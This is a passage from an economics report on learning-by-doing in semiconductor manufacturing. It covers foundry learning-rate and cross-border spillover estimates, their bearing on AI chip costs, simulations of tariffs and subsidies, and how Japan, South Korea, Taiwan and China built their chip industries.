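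| Own output only | −0.07 | – | – | 4.49% | 3.61–5.37% |
| Plus other products | −0.19 | 0.17 | – | 12.42% | 6.32–18.13% |
| Plus foreign output | −0.36 | 0.18 | 0.14 | 22.32% | 16.35–27.86% |

The first and last intervals do not overlap. The estimate depends much more on what counts as experience than on random error in the data.

When Taiwanese and Japanese foundries introduced 90 nm chips, their prices started high and fell quickly. Chinese foundries entered later at a lower price, which then fell slowly. If foundries learn only from their own output, the slow fall suggests that Chinese foundries learned little. If they also learn from foreign output, Chinese foundries started with much of the learning already done and had less left to gain. Goldberg and colleagues found the same pattern among other late entrants at 50–89 nm, and they use these differences in entry prices to estimate how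 much foreign output contributes to learning (µ).

A simple example shows how this works. Suppose foreign foundries have made 1,000 units with some technology, a unit costs 100 to make with no experience, and the entrant has never made any other chips. Using the unrounded estimates (γ = −0.364 and µ = 0.138), the entrant's first unit costs

100 × (1 + 0.138 × 1,000)^(−0.364) ≈ 17

if it can draw on foreign experience, and 100 if it cannot. If foreign output stays at 1,000, the entrant's cost then develops as follows:

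| Units the entrant has made | Cost with foreign experience | Cost without it |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 16.6 | 100 |
| 10 | 16.2 | 41.8 |
| 100 | 13.6 | 18.6 |
| 1,000 | 7.7 | 8.1 |

The entrant with access has lower costs throughout, but its costs fall much more slowly at first, as China's prices did. The entrant without access spends almost twice as much over the first 100 units but has nearly caught up by the time it has made 1,000. In this model, losing access to foreign experience makes entry much more expensive but not impossible.

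A foundry that already makes other chips would lose less. If it had made 500 units with other technologies, its first unit would cost about 14 with access and 19 without, or 40% more. This example is closer to an established chipmaker moving to a new process.

The estimate of 0.138 for µ means that a foundry learns about seven times as much from a unit of its own as from a foreign one. Foreign output can still add more to its experience in total because there is so much more of it. A foundry that has made 100 units while foreign foundries have made 1,000 gets 100 units of experience from its own output and 138 from theirs. Because more than half of its experience comes from abroad, doubling its own output to 200 raises its total experience by only 42% and lowers its cost by 12%, much less than the headline rate of 22%.

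The ratio of seven to one is uncertain. The standard error of µ implies a 95% interval of roughly 0.02 to 0.25, so a unit of own output could be worth from 4 to 40 foreign units. If γ stays the same, the first unit in the example costs 31 with access when µ is 0.02 and 13 when µ is 0.25.

In the model, Taiwanese foundries also give up profits in order to learn. Goldberg and colleagues calculate that prices would be about 9% higher in Taiwan, and 2% higher in Japan, if foundries ignored the future savings from extra output. If so, TSMC already takes much of the benefit of its learning into account without a subsidy, and an entrant has to compete with prices that TSMC has deliberately kept low. But the model assumes that firms are forward-looking, so the calculation is not independent evidence that TSMC behaves this way.

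### How much confidence the foundry estimates deserve

A lower entry price could come from subsidies as well as learning. The study controls for wages and for subsidies that stay constant over time, but a government might subsidise a foundry most heavily when it enters. Goldberg and colleagues cannot rule this out for China, though they think it is unlikely to be the whole explanation because late entrants in other countries also started with low prices. Learning cannot be the whole explanation either. In their equation, foreign output always counts for less than own output, so spillovers alone would not let an entrant undercut a leader that has already produced more.

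The study's spillover measure, µ, includes more than lessons from other foundries. Suppliers such as ASML improve their machines by working with one customer and then sell the better machines to others. Chip designers carry specifications from one foundry to the next, and foundries license technology and hire each other's engineers. The study cannot separate these channels, so part of µ may reflect what a foundry gains by buying newer equipment.

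Because Goldberg and colleagues treat each country as one supplier, their study counts learning between two Taiwanese foundries as one supplier learning from itself. The spillover argument for a national subsidy requires learning to spread more easily within a country than across borders, which the study therefore cannot test. Irwin and Klenow could test this because they had data on individual firms, but only for memory chips, which Goldberg and colleagues leave out.

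The data also record the price of a wafer, not the cost of a working chip. Foundries and buyers share the risk of low yield. One TSMC contract, for example, guaranteed a yield of at least 65% on the first 300 wafers. If yield rises above the guaranteed level, the buyer may get more working chips at the same wafer price. The estimates therefore probably miss some of the yield improvements that factory studies observe.

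The results change little under different assumptions about competition. The learning rate is 22.9% if foundries compete on price instead of quantity, and 22.1% if each sells a differentiated product and ignores its rivals' reactions. The results have changed more between drafts. The July 2024 version described learning as "smaller than commonly believed", and Goldberg and colleagues' slides *Industrial Policy in Chips* (2025) still called learning from a foundry's own output small. The 2026 version describes it as strong and in line with what the industry believes. Large spillovers across borders appear in all three versions, so they deserve more confidence than the exact learning rate.

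### What carries over to AI chips

The foundry data end in 2019, before TSMC began selling 5 nm and 3 nm chips, and none of these studies estimates a learning rate for AI chips. Some parts of an AI chip also resemble the products in the older data more closely than other parts do.

The logic dies are the closest match. Goldberg and colleagues define a technology by line width and wafer size, so a foundry's experience carries over to new chip designs on the same process. A foundry can apply what it learns from phone chips to AI chips. Yearly design changes still create new problems for engineers, and a change of process creates many more. Appleyard and colleagues found that memory makers did most of the difficult learning on the first chip of a new family and had fewer problems with its smaller successors.

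The same improvement in a factory is worth more for an AI chip than for a phone chip, because AI chips are larger. A common refinement of the simple yield formula, used in *Uncertainty-Aware End-to-End Co-Design of Neural Network Processors* (2026), allows for the fact that defects tend to cluster:

Y = (1 + D × A/a)^(−a)

Y is the yield, D is defect density, A is die area, and a measures how clustered the defects are, with lower values for stronger clustering. Suppose a is 2 and engineers reduce D from 0.5 to 0.4 defects per square centimetre. The cost of a working chip then falls by 8% if its area is 1 cm² and by 25% if its area is 8 cm². A learning rate estimated from small chips could therefore be much too low for large ones.

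The DRAM results are the nearest guide to learning rates in HBM, but they are more than thirty years old and cover single chips, whereas HBM makers must also stack and connect them. Three firms still make practically all HBM, although each new generation would give newcomers a chance to enter if experience still carried over between generations as weakly as Irwin and Klenow found. The three firms' experience in stacking may carry over better, or newcomers may lack equipment or customers, but the old data are not enough to tell these explanations apart.

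Advanced packaging has no comparable estimate, though learning there could save a lot of money because a packaging error can ruin expensive components that already worked. If the dies and memory for one processor cost $100 and packaging costs $10, a packaging yield of 80% brings the cost of each working processor to about $138. A yield of 95% brings it down to about $116, saving $22, more than twice the cost of the packaging itself.

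A learning rate for AI chips calculated from the price of computing power would be misleading, because better chip designs also lower that price. According to Epoch AI's *Trends in AI*, the total computing power of the AI chips sold each quarter grows about 2.5-fold a year. If cumulative sales grew at the same pace and better designs cut the price of computing power by 30% a year, an experience curve would show a learning rate of 24%, even if no factory had improved. Some of the apparent progress also comes from using less precise numbers. Del Sozzo and colleagues point out that "Huang's law", a popular claim about the speed of Nvidia's chips, compares 16-bit arithmetic on older chips with 4-bit arithmetic on newer ones. The resulting rate of progress is nearly double the one they find themselves.

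The estimates are hardest to apply to a country that cannot buy the best equipment. Goldberg and colleagues measured spillovers when foundries in most countries could buy similar machines and work with the same customers, and they stress that firms can stop sharing knowledge. The stylised entrant's cost without foreign experience is the most extreme case. Export controls are less extreme in practice, because a country's engineers keep what they already know and can still change jobs or study finished chips. But a foundry without EUV machines can use only part of what TSMC has learned with them, even if it hires TSMC's engineers. It also has to develop its own methods on different equipment, and Hatch and Mowery found that firms in this situation lose knowledge even between their own plants.

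Restrictions may also slow learning in the countries that impose them. *The structure of technological learning* (2026), a study of the machines that make hydrogen from water, warns that equipment export bans and domestic-content rules can trap knowledge in separate regional industries, slowing the overall fall in costs. In chipmaking, however, TSMC already has far more experience at the frontier than any Chinese foundry. TSMC would therefore lose little by no longer learning from Chinese foundries, which would lose access to much of the world's experience.

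## Simulations of tariffs and subsidies for chipmakers

A learning rate measures how costs respond to output, but not how much a tariff or subsidy would change output, prices or the number of firms. To estimate those effects, economists build a model of the industry, choose its parameters so that it reproduces observed prices and market shares, and then run it again with a different policy. The difference between the two runs is the estimated effect. Nobody can compare the second run with a real industry, so the estimate depends heavily on the model's assumptions about how firms compete and learn.

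### Opening Japan's memory market

Baldwin and Krugman simulated the market from 1978 to 1983 for 16-kilobit memory chips, the first chips that Japan exported on a large scale. American firms had 88% of their home market and 72% of sales in third countries, but only 13% of the Japanese market, even though the chips were nearly identical and cheap to ship. Japan's large electronics companies both made and bought chips, and American firms accused them of buying from one another to keep foreigners out.

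The model has six identical American firms and three identical Japanese ones. Each firm chooses its capacity, K, at the start and keeps it for the life of the product. Its yield rises with the number of batches it has run, so after t periods its output of working chips per period is

K × (Kt)^θ = K^(1+θ) × t^θ

Baldwin and Krugman set the exponent b of the experience curve at 0.28, a learning rate of about 18%, which gives θ = 0.389. In their model, a firm that doubles its capacity therefore makes 2.6 times as many working chips, and each chip costs 24% less. The model assumes that firms learn nothing from one another.

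Baldwin and Krugman had no data on costs, so they assumed that firms just broke even and inferred costs from the average price of $1.47. They found that American firms would have had about 6% lower costs than Japanese firms at the same output. They also inferred the size of the trade barrier. American firms would have sold much more in Japan if they had competed there as they did at home, and a 26% tariff would account for the shortfall. Any preference Japanese buyers had for familiar suppliers therefore counts as protection too.

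They then removed the barrier, and in a separate run had both countries impose 100% tariffs:

| | Japan closed (actual case) | Japan open | Both closed |
|---|---|---|---|
| American firms | 6 | 7 | 7 |
| Japanese firms | 3 | 0 | 5 |
| Price in the United States | $1.47 | $1.30 | $1.49 |
| Price in Japan | $1.47 | $1.37 | $2.19 |

With the Japanese market open, no Japanese firm enters. Each had sold about 70% of its chips at home. Losing some of those sales would reduce its output and raise its costs, which would lose it more sales, until production was no longer profitable. Welfare (buyers' gains plus firms' profits) rises by 6% in Japan and by 11% in the United States, which the model combines with third countries.

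Protection had therefore created an export industry and still left Japan worse off. In Krugman's example of digital widgets, the protected firm's high profits more than made up for the higher price at home. In the memory chip model, new firms enter until almost no profit is left, so Japan has little profit to offset its buyers' losses. An informal barrier also raises no tariff revenue.

This result partly follows from the assumption that firms broke even. Baldwin and Krugman also modeled each generation of chips separately. Japanese firms went on to dominate the 64-kilobit generation, and the simulation excludes any benefit they got from their experience with the earlier chip. Irwin and Klenow later found that experience seldom carried over between generations. Baldwin and Krugman also left out any benefits to other Japanese industries.

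Baldwin and Krugman were more worried about the model's assumptions about how firms compete. In standard models of quantity competition, each firm expects its rivals' sales to stay the same when it sells more. With such steep learning, only about two firms could break even under that assumption, yet nine large ones existed. To keep all nine in business, the model assumes that American firms expect total sales at home to rise by 3.76 chips for each extra chip they sell, so they limit their sales to avoid lowering the price. Baldwin and Krugman found such high values implausible. Yields may have improved with time more than with output. Large firms would then have had less of an advantage, and opening Japan's market might not have eliminated its firms.

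### Subsidies as insurance against a trade disruption

Governments now often justify chip subsidies by citing the risk of losing access to chips made in Taiwan. Miao (2024), in *Technology Rivalry and Resilience Under Trade Disruptions*, includes this risk in a model of advanced foundries. The data cover foundries' capacity, shipments and revenue at each process node from the early 2000s to 2023, and individual fabs from 2015. The firms in the estimated model are TSMC, Samsung, GlobalFoundries, UMC and SMIC. The subsidy simulations focus on TSMC and Samsung because GlobalFoundries and UMC no longer compete at the most advanced nodes and SMIC has little reason to innovate without protection.

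Each quarter, one firm may spend money on research to reach the next node. Firms in the model cannot skip nodes, and over 90% of actual upgrades moved a foundry forward by only one node. The firms then decide how much capacity to build in the United States, China and the rest of the world, before they learn whether trade has broken down. If it has, each plant can supply only its own region.

Without disruptions, buyers everywhere share the benefit of a US subsidy, so the best rate for the United States is low. A disruption keeps the output of American plants at home, which makes the plants more valuable to American buyers. If the chance of disruption is 20% and technology does not change, the best subsidy is 9.4% of investment and raises US welfare by 1.0%. Allowing for innovation raises the best rate to 16.7% and the gain to 3.5%. If the chance of disruption is 35%, the best rate is 25%,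 the same as the CHIPS Act's original tax credit, and the gain is 6%.

That is a very high risk. It applies again each quarter, so trade would break down about a third of the time. TSMC's Arizona grant also adds about another 10% of its investment, and the risk in the model would have to be even higher to justify both. But the model counts only the average gain to chip buyers, and a cautious government might pay more. It also assumes that American plants keep running at full capacity during a disruption.

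Miao also simulates the CHIPS Act's restrictions on investment in China as a ban on TSMC and Samsung building plants there. The ban leaves SMIC as the only supplier to Chinese buyers whenever trade breaks down, much as Japan's closed market gave Japanese firms a safe base. At a 20% risk of disruption, moving from 7 nm to 5 nm becomes 113% more valuable to SMIC. The restrictions would reduce SMIC's research effort only if they also more than doubled its research costs by cutting it off from foreign knowledge, and the model cannot show whether they do.

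### Moving a TSMC plant to the United States

*Industrial Policy, Location Choice, and Firm Performance in High-Tech Manufacturing*, by Zhuo and Tiew, examines whether a subsidy would persuade TSMC to build. The paper uses 11,927 wafer orders from late 2003 to 2015, records of fab investment from 1995 to 2015, and foundries' published accounts. In its model, manufacturers bid for each order, and the winner can charge roughly what the order would have cost the runner-up to fill. The bidders include the main foundries and companies that make their own chips but sell spare capacity.

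Because policy has changed so often since TSMC announced its Arizona plants, Zhuo and Tiew study an older plant instead. Fab 14 in Taiwan opened in 2004 with TSMC's most advanced process and reached 40 nm in 2008. They simulate TSMC's total profits through 2015 with Fab 14 in Taiwan and with the same plant in the United States, in billions of dollars:

| Policies in force | Fab 14 in Taiwan | Fab 14 in the United States | Difference |
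|---|---|---|---|
| None | 74.0 | 72.1 | −1.8 |
| US export controls | 67.8 | 66.3 | −1.6 |
| Chinese tax exemptions | 70.6 | 68.8 | −1.8 |
| Both | 65.0 | 63.4 | −1.6 |
| Both, plus US import tariffs | 65.0 | 70.9 | +5.9 |

(Some differences do not match the totals because of rounding.)

Having the plant in the United States costs TSMC little while the plant's technology is advanced. Production costs are about 9% higher than in Taiwan, but being in the same region as the customer saves about 8%, and most buyers of advanced chips were American. TSMC's losses come later, when more foundries can make the same chips and more of the buyers are in Asia.

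The American plant would also require $1.2 billion more investment. Zhuo and Tiew estimate that support at CHIPS Act rates would be worth $1.3 billion (a $0.8 billion grant and a $0.5 billion tax credit). This would cover the extra investment but not the $1.8 billion of lost profit, so they conclude that moving would not pay.

However, the $0.5 billion estimate for the tax credit comes from multiplying the credit by a 26% tax rate, as if it only reduced taxable income. At its full value, a 25% credit on a $7.8 billion investment would be worth nearly $2 billion. Total support would then be about $2.7 billion, against costs of $3 billion. With a 35% credit, moving would be profitable. The simulation also does not discount future cash flows, although the subsidies arrive early and most of the losses come late. The finding that CHIPS Act support is too small is therefore much less secure than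 the estimate of the cost gap.

A tariff changes the result because it raises the price at which the American plant can win orders. Suppose a wafer costs 104 to make in the United States and 100 in Asia. Without a tariff, the Asian foundry wins the order at 104. With a tariff of 10 on the imported wafer, the American plant wins at 110. TSMC earns 6 on an order it would have lost, and the buyer pays 6 more.

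Most of TSMC's $5.9 billion gain therefore probably comes from American chip buyers. Zhuo and Tiew expect those buyers to lose heavily but do not estimate the loss. The estimate of TSMC's gain may be too high, because the simulation moves only one plant. If other foundries also moved to the United States, they would compete for the same orders and drive the price back down.

### Why the models give different answers

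Only Baldwin and Krugman's model includes learning by doing. It assumes that higher output raises yields, so it is not evidence that protection speeds up learning. Miao leaves out learning by doing because foundries keep their yields confidential. In Miao's model, a subsidy can still speed up technical progress by making research more profitable, but this accounts for only about 15% of the US gain. In Zhuo and Tiew's model, costs fall over time no matter how much a foundry produces, so no policy can change how fast TSMC learns.

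*Industrial Subsidies When There Is Learning-by-Doing*, by Thurk, Goldberg and colleagues, includes both learning and subsidies in a model of foundries. In the model, learning amplifies the effect of a subsidy, while international competition for buyers such as Nvidia weakens it. The estimates in the previous section suggest how large the amplification might be. The example foundry there had made 100 units and could learn from 1,000 foreign units. If a subsidy led it to make 20 more, its later costs would be about 3% lower.

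The models' results also differ on who gains abroad, mainly because the policies they simulate differ. Japan's barrier reduced American firms' output and raised prices for buyers everywhere. A subsidy adds capacity, so foreign buyers can benefit. In Miao's model, a 25% US subsidy raises welfare in other regions by 4.6% when the risk of disruption is 20%. About 70% of that gain comes from faster innovation, the least certain part of the model. Miao estimates that a foundry trying to catch up pays 22% as much as the leader for the same research effort, but the 95% interval runs from 7% to 92%. Foreign buyers could lose if American plants were much more expensive to build, because the subsidy would then mostly move capacity out of their regions without lowering world prices.

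Whether the policy is worth its cost depends on whose gains the model counts. Baldwin and Krugman count buyers and domestic firms. Miao subtracts the subsidy's cost from American buyers' gains and ignores profits. This is reasonable while the subsidised foundries are Taiwanese and Korean, but it would understate the benefits of supporting Intel. Zhuo and Tiew count only TSMC's profits, so a policy can look good in their results while making the United States poorer.

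None of the three studies is specifically about AI chips. Miao divides demand among countries by sales of computers, phones and tablets, which gives the United States 25%. American companies buy a much larger share of AI chips, so more of the benefit would stay in the country and the best subsidy would probably be higher. Zhuo and Tiew assume that buyers order the same number of chips whatever the price. They acknowledge that the assumption fits high-end processors less well, since these make up more of the final product's cost.

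### When several governments intervene

In another run, both countries close their markets, as could happen if the United States retaliated. Each country's firms lose export sales and learn less, and both countries are worse off than under Japanese protection alone. Japan suffers more because its market is smaller, and chip prices there rise by 49%, compared with about 1% in the United States.

A subsidy race could turn out differently, since subsidies lower prices. Neither Miao nor Goldberg and colleagues have simulated one. Miao expects governments to raise their subsidies in response to one another, possibly until only the chipmakers benefit. *International Spillovers of Industrial Policy in the Global Semiconductor Sector* (Goldberg, Juhasz and colleagues, 2025) suggests that learning across borders leads governments to subsidise too much. In Miao's model, by contrast, a single government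 subsidises too little for the world as a whole because some of the benefits go to other countries. Both could be right if governments underestimate how much of the benefit goes abroad.

In Zhuo and Tiew's simulations, policies in two countries hurt a company in a third. With Fab 14 in Taiwan, US export controls cost TSMC $6.1 billion and Chinese tax exemptions cost it $3.4 billion. Together they cost it $9.0 billion, slightly less than the sum, because some of the Chinese customers it loses to the export controls would have switched to subsidised Chinese foundries anyway.

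## How Japan, South Korea, Taiwan and China built their chip industries

Unlike simulations, national histories show what happened when governments actually protected and subsidised chipmakers, though not what would have happened without that support.

The United States had no foreign leader to catch up with. Its armed forces bought most of the early integrated circuits, and those orders let manufacturers learn to mass-produce them. According to Goldberg and colleagues, the Army, Navy and Air Force each paid for a different way of connecting large numbers of transistors, and military contracts required firms to share technology. *Trade Politics and the Semiconductor Industry* (Irwin, 1996) reports that the military's share of American chip sales fell from about half in the early 1960s to 10% by 1981 as civilian demand grew.

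Countries that came later could buy or copy what American firms had already developed:

| | State support | Foreign technology | Early customers | Position by 2022 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Japan | Closed market, joint research | American patents and machines | Its own electronics companies | Led in memory in the 1980s, then fell behind |
| South Korea | Cheap credit, protected market, public research | American licences and alliances | Foreign buyers of memory | Leader in memory |
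| Taiwan | Public laboratory, part of TSMC's capital | Licence and training from RCA | Watchmakers, then foreign chip designers | Leader in foundry work |
| China | Tax breaks, state investment funds | Joint ventures, imported machines, foreign engineers | Little final demand at home until the 2010s | Several years behind in logic chips |

### Japan's closed market and joint research

Japanese manufacturers began with American patents. Sony used Western Electric patents to build its first transistor radio in 1955, according to the Semiconductor History Museum of Japan's *Trends in the Semiconductor Industry*. The Ministry of International Trade and Industry (MITI) decided which firms could license foreign technology, and in 40% of cases it forced changes that favoured the Japanese firm. In 1962 NEC obtained the exclusive Japanese rights to Fairchild's planar process, later the basis of integrated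 circuits. Fairchild had asked for a fee of 7% but accepted 4.5%, according to the museum's *NEC Obtained the Exclusive License of Planar Patent in Japan*. Across all industries, Japanese companies signed more than 40,000 technology contracts between 1951 and 1984 and paid only about $17 billion for them, according to the National Research Council's *U.S.-Japan Strategic Alliances in the Semiconductor Industry* (1992).

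American firms licensed their technology to Japanese companies partly because they had trouble selling chips in Japan. Until 1975 the Japanese government limited chip imports with quotas and practically banned foreign investment in the industry. Companies such as Motorola and Intel had to delay or abandon plans to enter the market, and settled for royalties. The closed market therefore gave Japanese firms cheaper access to technology as well as guaranteed customers. Baldwin and Krugman's simulation leaves out the effect on access to technology.

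Many of those customers were the chipmakers. Ten large electronics companies made 80% of Japan's chips and bought half of the chips used there. When the government removed formal import barriers in 1975, American firms' share of the market hardly changed. The American industry blamed hidden government pressure, but Irwin describes the industry's evidence as anecdotal and points instead to the Japanese companies' long-standing ties with one another.

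From 1976 to 1979 MITI sponsored joint research on very-large-scale integration (VLSI), which meant putting far more transistors on a chip. Fujitsu, Hitachi, Mitsubishi Electric, NEC and Toshiba took part. They wanted to match IBM's next generation of computers, and they worked mainly on printing finer patterns and improving the silicon. METI, MITI's successor, puts the cost at 73 billion yen, of which the state paid 29 billion. Even this programme relied on foreign technology. *VLSI Revisited* (Sigurdson, 2004) cites an estimate that a quarter to a third of the money went on equipment from the United States.

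Japan's share of the world chip market rose from 28% in 1975 to 52% in 1988, and its share of the DRAM market rose from under 30% in 1978 to 75% in 1986. The VLSI programme probably deserves only part of the credit, because Japanese firms had already taken 40% of the market for 16-kilobit memory by 1979, the programme's last year. American firms had invested cautiously after the recession of 1974–75 and could not meet demand when it recovered. Japanese firms kept investing through downturns, spending about 28% of their sales on plant and equipment between 1978 and 1985, compared with 16% for American firms. Japanese chips also had fewer defects than American ones, according to tests that Hewlett-Packard published in 1981.

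Sigurdson reports that some company insiders thought the VLSI programme had helped only Japan's equipment makers. *Japanese Research Consortia* (Branstetter and Sakakibara, 1997), a more systematic study of such programmes, found that firms that often joined government-sponsored consortia spent more on research and got more out of it, partly because they learned from one another. The result takes into account that more productive firms may have joined more often, but it is an average over many consortia.

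Japan's chip subsidies look small relative to the companies' total sales but much larger relative to their chip sales. According to METI, subsidies came to at most 0.3–0.5% of the five companies' sales between 1973 and 1984, compared with 1.3–4.1% for Chinese chip companies between 2009 and 2017. But the Japanese companies were large electrical manufacturers, and chips were only part of their sales. Sigurdson calculates that the VLSI programme alone added research money worth 3–4% of Japanese chip sales in its early years, although this may include the companies' own contributions. Measured against chip sales, Japan's support looks much more like China's, but neither measure includes the value of a closed market.

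Japan's lead did not last. Five of the world's ten largest chip companies were Japanese in 1990, three in 2000 and none in 2020, according to rankings in Bown and Wang. Sigurdson attributes the decline partly to companies staying with DRAM too long and partly to lower investment during the recession of the early 1990s. From the mid-1990s the government and the companies set up many new research consortia, but these did not restore the lead. Joint research on finer patterns had suited memory chips, which everyone made to the same design, but it was probably less useful to firms that had to decide which new chips to design.

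### The American response

By the mid-1980s all but two of the American firms that sold DRAM on the open market had stopped making it. In 1986 the US government, under pressure from the industry, reached an agreement with Japan. The Japanese government promised to stop its firms from "dumping" chips (selling them at unfairly low prices) in the United States and other markets, and to help foreign firms win 20% of the Japanese market within five years. In 1987 the Reagan administration decided that Japan had broken the agreement and announced 100% tariffs on $300 million of Japanese imports.

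Foreign firms' share of the Japanese market reached 20.2% at the end of 1992. The price rules were less successful. Baldwin (1994), in *The impact of the 1986 US-Japan semiconductor agreement*, argues that the rules hurt American industry more than Japanese industry. They set a minimum price that guaranteed unusually high profits to memory makers, and Japanese firms had about 90% of that business. The minimum also made no allowance for the learning curve, which can make it sensible to sell early chips below cost. It did not apply inside Japan, which put foreign computer makers at a disadvantage to Japanese rivals. American computer companies campaigned against the price rules, and the two governments dropped them in 1991. By then, higher prices had made it easier for chipmakers in other countries to enter the market at a profit.

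The US government also copied part of the Japanese approach. In 1987 fourteen American companies founded SEMATECH, a consortium for research on chip manufacturing, and the Defense Department paid about half of its $200 million annual budget. *High-tech R&D subsidies* (Irwin and Klenow, 1996) considers two reasons why companies might join. They might want to commit one another to research that benefits the whole industry, in which case they should spend more on research and a subsidy may be justified. Or they might want to avoid repeating one another's work, in which case they should spend less and need no subsidy. The paper compares members with other American chip firms, using data from 1970 to 1993, and finds that SEMATECH led its members to cut their research spending by about $300 million a year, which supports the second explanation.

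Flamm and Wang, in *SEMATECH Revisited*, think the conclusion goes too far. The estimate was only marginally significant, and the sample included only six of the fourteen members. Companies that plan research together may spend less on it even when some of the benefits spread to others. SEMATECH's projects may also have made a company's own research more worthwhile instead of replacing it. However, federal funding ended in 1996 and the members then paid more than they had before, so by that time, at least, SEMATECH did not need the subsidy.

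American chipmakers recovered in the 1990s, mainly in products other than DRAM, which Intel and most other American producers had given up. The industry had turned to logic chips just as demand for personal computers grew rapidly. This makes it hard to credit the recovery to SEMATECH or the 1986 agreement.

### South Korea's credit and licences

South Korea was still poor when its government chose semiconductors as a strategic product in its plan for 1977–1981. Income per head was $459, about the same as in Guatemala. The government built an industrial estate for chip and computer companies, protected the home market and gave Samsung and Hyundai subsidised credit. It also founded a public research institute, ETRI, to work with the country's large conglomerates, and it paid for most Korean chip research through the 1980s.

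The government also used its purchases of telephone equipment to obtain technology. It persuaded foreign suppliers, including Ericsson, to share some of their switching technology and train ETRI's staff. ETRI then designed a telephone exchange suited to developing countries with large rural populations, and private Korean firms produced it.

South Korea's conglomerates turned to American companies for memory chip technology. Micron licensed technology to Samsung in the early 1980s. Samsung, Goldstar and Hyundai formed 22 technology alliances between 1983 and 1985, and each bought companies in the United States, which gave it access to engineers there. Japanese firms shared much less technology because they expected the Koreans to become competitors.

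Memory chips suited newcomers because buyers could easily replace one firm's DRAM with another's. According to Sigurdson, large buyers turned to Korean and Taiwanese suppliers when Japanese firms dominated the market. South Korea's share of American chip imports rose from 6% in 1987 to 16% in 1999. In 1992 Micron, which had helped Samsung to start, asked the US government for tariffs on Samsung's chips. By 2000 Samsung was the second-largest chip company in the world.

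### Taiwan's public laboratory and TSMC

Taiwan had no conglomerates of this size. In 1974 most of its private chip firms only assembled chips and were too small to bring in manufacturing technology from abroad, according to Wang's *Technology Transfer in Taiwan's Semiconductor Industry, 1974-1983* (2003). The government therefore built the first factory itself. Its economics minister, Y. S. Sun, took advice from Pan Wen-Yuan, an engineer at the American electronics company RCA. They decided that Taiwan had to acquire American technology and would benefit from the Chinese engineers working for American firms, according to the National Academies' *Taiwan's Industrial Technology Research Institute*.

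Taiwan's Industrial Technology Research Institute (ITRI), a public laboratory, signed a contract with RCA in 1976. Asterisk's *The Institute Behind Taiwan's Chip Dominance* puts the cost at $10 million. ITRI sent more than 30 engineers to RCA's American plants to learn every stage from design to packaging. Many of the engineers had studied abroad, and most had worked in electronics, according to Taiwan Insight's *A Short History of Semiconductor Technology in Taiwan* (2024). An ITRI veteran interviewed by the Computer History Museum (2012) recalled that ITRI built a demonstration factory at the same time because it wanted to create an industry as well as do research.

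The factory opened in 1977 and made chips for electronic watches and musical cards. Within six months its yield was 70%, compared with 50% in RCA's own factories. But watch chips were simple, and Taiwan was still far from the frontier. ITRI took three years to transfer RCA's 7-micron process to Taiwan (a micron is 1,000 nanometres) and another three to pass it on to UMC, a new private company. By then the leading American and Japanese firms had reached 1.5 microns.

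ITRI kept developing more advanced processes, and TSMC, the first company to work purely as a foundry, started from these. The state's development fund provided 48.3% of TSMC's initial $48 million and Philips 27.5%, according to TechInsights. The rest came from Taiwanese companies, which the government pressed to invest. TSMC began production in 1987 in a factory leased from ITRI, and Philips was an important early customer. By the end of 1988 TSMC had raised $282 million, and Bown and Wang put the government's contribution at $100 million.

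TSMC therefore did not need to design a successful chip or find buyers for one. Its later customers, many of them American design companies, probably also brought technical knowledge with their orders.

### Europe's research programme and China's plans

Public money and access to foreign technology did not always produce a leading chip industry. In 1989 European governments and companies started the Joint European Submicron Silicon Initiative (JESSI) to make Europe less dependent on American and Japanese chips. Its initial budget of about $3.5 billion was later cut to $2.4 billion, of which national governments and the European Commission paid half. Philips withdrew from most of the work for financial reasons, and JESSI expelled the British company ICL from key projects after Fujitsu bought it.

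JESSI developed new memory chips, testing machines and a lithography machine, but Europe's share of the world chip market fell in the first half of the 1990s. Sigurdson doubts that the programme's results justified the cost, but does not call it a failure. The Dutch company ASML later became the leader in lithography, though it is unclear how much JESSI contributed.

China's government has supported chip production since the 1960s. From the 1980s it tried to obtain technology through joint ventures and other partnerships with foreign firms, as it did in other industries, but in chips it repeatedly failed to attract the partners it wanted. The political scientist John Minnich, whose research Goldberg and colleagues cite, attributes this to the government's weak bargaining power. In cars and wind turbines, it could demand technology in return for access to Chinese buyers. But until the 2010s,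 much of the electronics made in China was exported and final demand within the country was low, so foreign chipmakers had little to lose by refusing to share technology.

Another explanation is that Japan, South Korea and Taiwan were American allies, which Goldberg and colleagues think gave them better access to technology. Both explanations are plausible, and the countries' histories are not enough to tell their effects apart. China's late start also mattered. Its chip industry began in earnest only in the late 1990s, according to Bown and Wang.

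In 2014 the Chinese government published new guidelines for the chip industry and set up its national investment fund. The fund had 138.7 billion yuan ($20.6 billion), and local governments had funds worth about another 333 billion yuan ($49.4 billion) by 2017, according to METI. In 2015 the "Made in China 2025" plan set market share targets for Chinese chipmakers. To acquire foreign technology, Tsinghua Unigroup tried to buy Micron in 2015 and a Chinese investment fund tried to buy the German equipment maker Aixtron in 2016, but the US government discouraged or blocked these deals. Chinese programmes to recruit engineers from Taiwan and South Korea were more successful.

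Before the export controls of 2022, China had about 7% of the world market for chip manufacturing and 1% of the market for chipmaking machines, according to Georgetown University figures that Goldberg and colleagues cite. Its firms were competitive in packaging and produced older chips in large volumes, but they didn't lead in any part of the supply chain. SMIC was several years behind TSMC.

### Could a country do it alone?

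Goldberg and colleagues conclude that none of the chip industries they studied outside the United States developed without substantial foreign technology. The other histories are consistent with this. Japan had American patents and equipment, South Korea had a licence from Micron and other foreign alliances, and Taiwan had technology from RCA. China and Europe show that foreign technology was not enough by itself.

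The finding only weakly supports the claim that foreign technology is necessary. Americans invented the integrated circuit, so any later industry outside the United States would have used some foreign technology, and "substantial" has no precise definition here. Comparing countries that had access to foreign technology with countries that did not would be more informative. Goldberg and colleagues do not cover the Soviet Union, which built a chip industry despite Western export controls. Of the countries they do cover, China had the least access, but it could still buy foreign machines and hire foreign engineers.

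The histories also don't show how much each policy contributed. There are only a few cases, and researchers have written far more about successes such as TSMC than about companies that took public money and disappeared. Governments adopted several policies at once. South Korea combined cheap credit, trade protection, public research and foreign licences, so nobody can tell which of these it needed. Comparing countries helps a little. Taiwan relied mainly on its public laboratory, cheap loans and tax breaks, and it sold to foreign customers, so a protected home market was probably not essential.

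A country cut off from foreign chipmaking equipment loses the cheapest way to catch up. None of the successful latecomers had to develop its own machines before starting production. Japan came closest to replacing foreign equipment. Nikon introduced its first modern lithography machine in 1980, when one American firm had about 90% of the market, and Canon followed in 1983. But lithography machines were much simpler then, and Japanese engineers could buy and study American ones.

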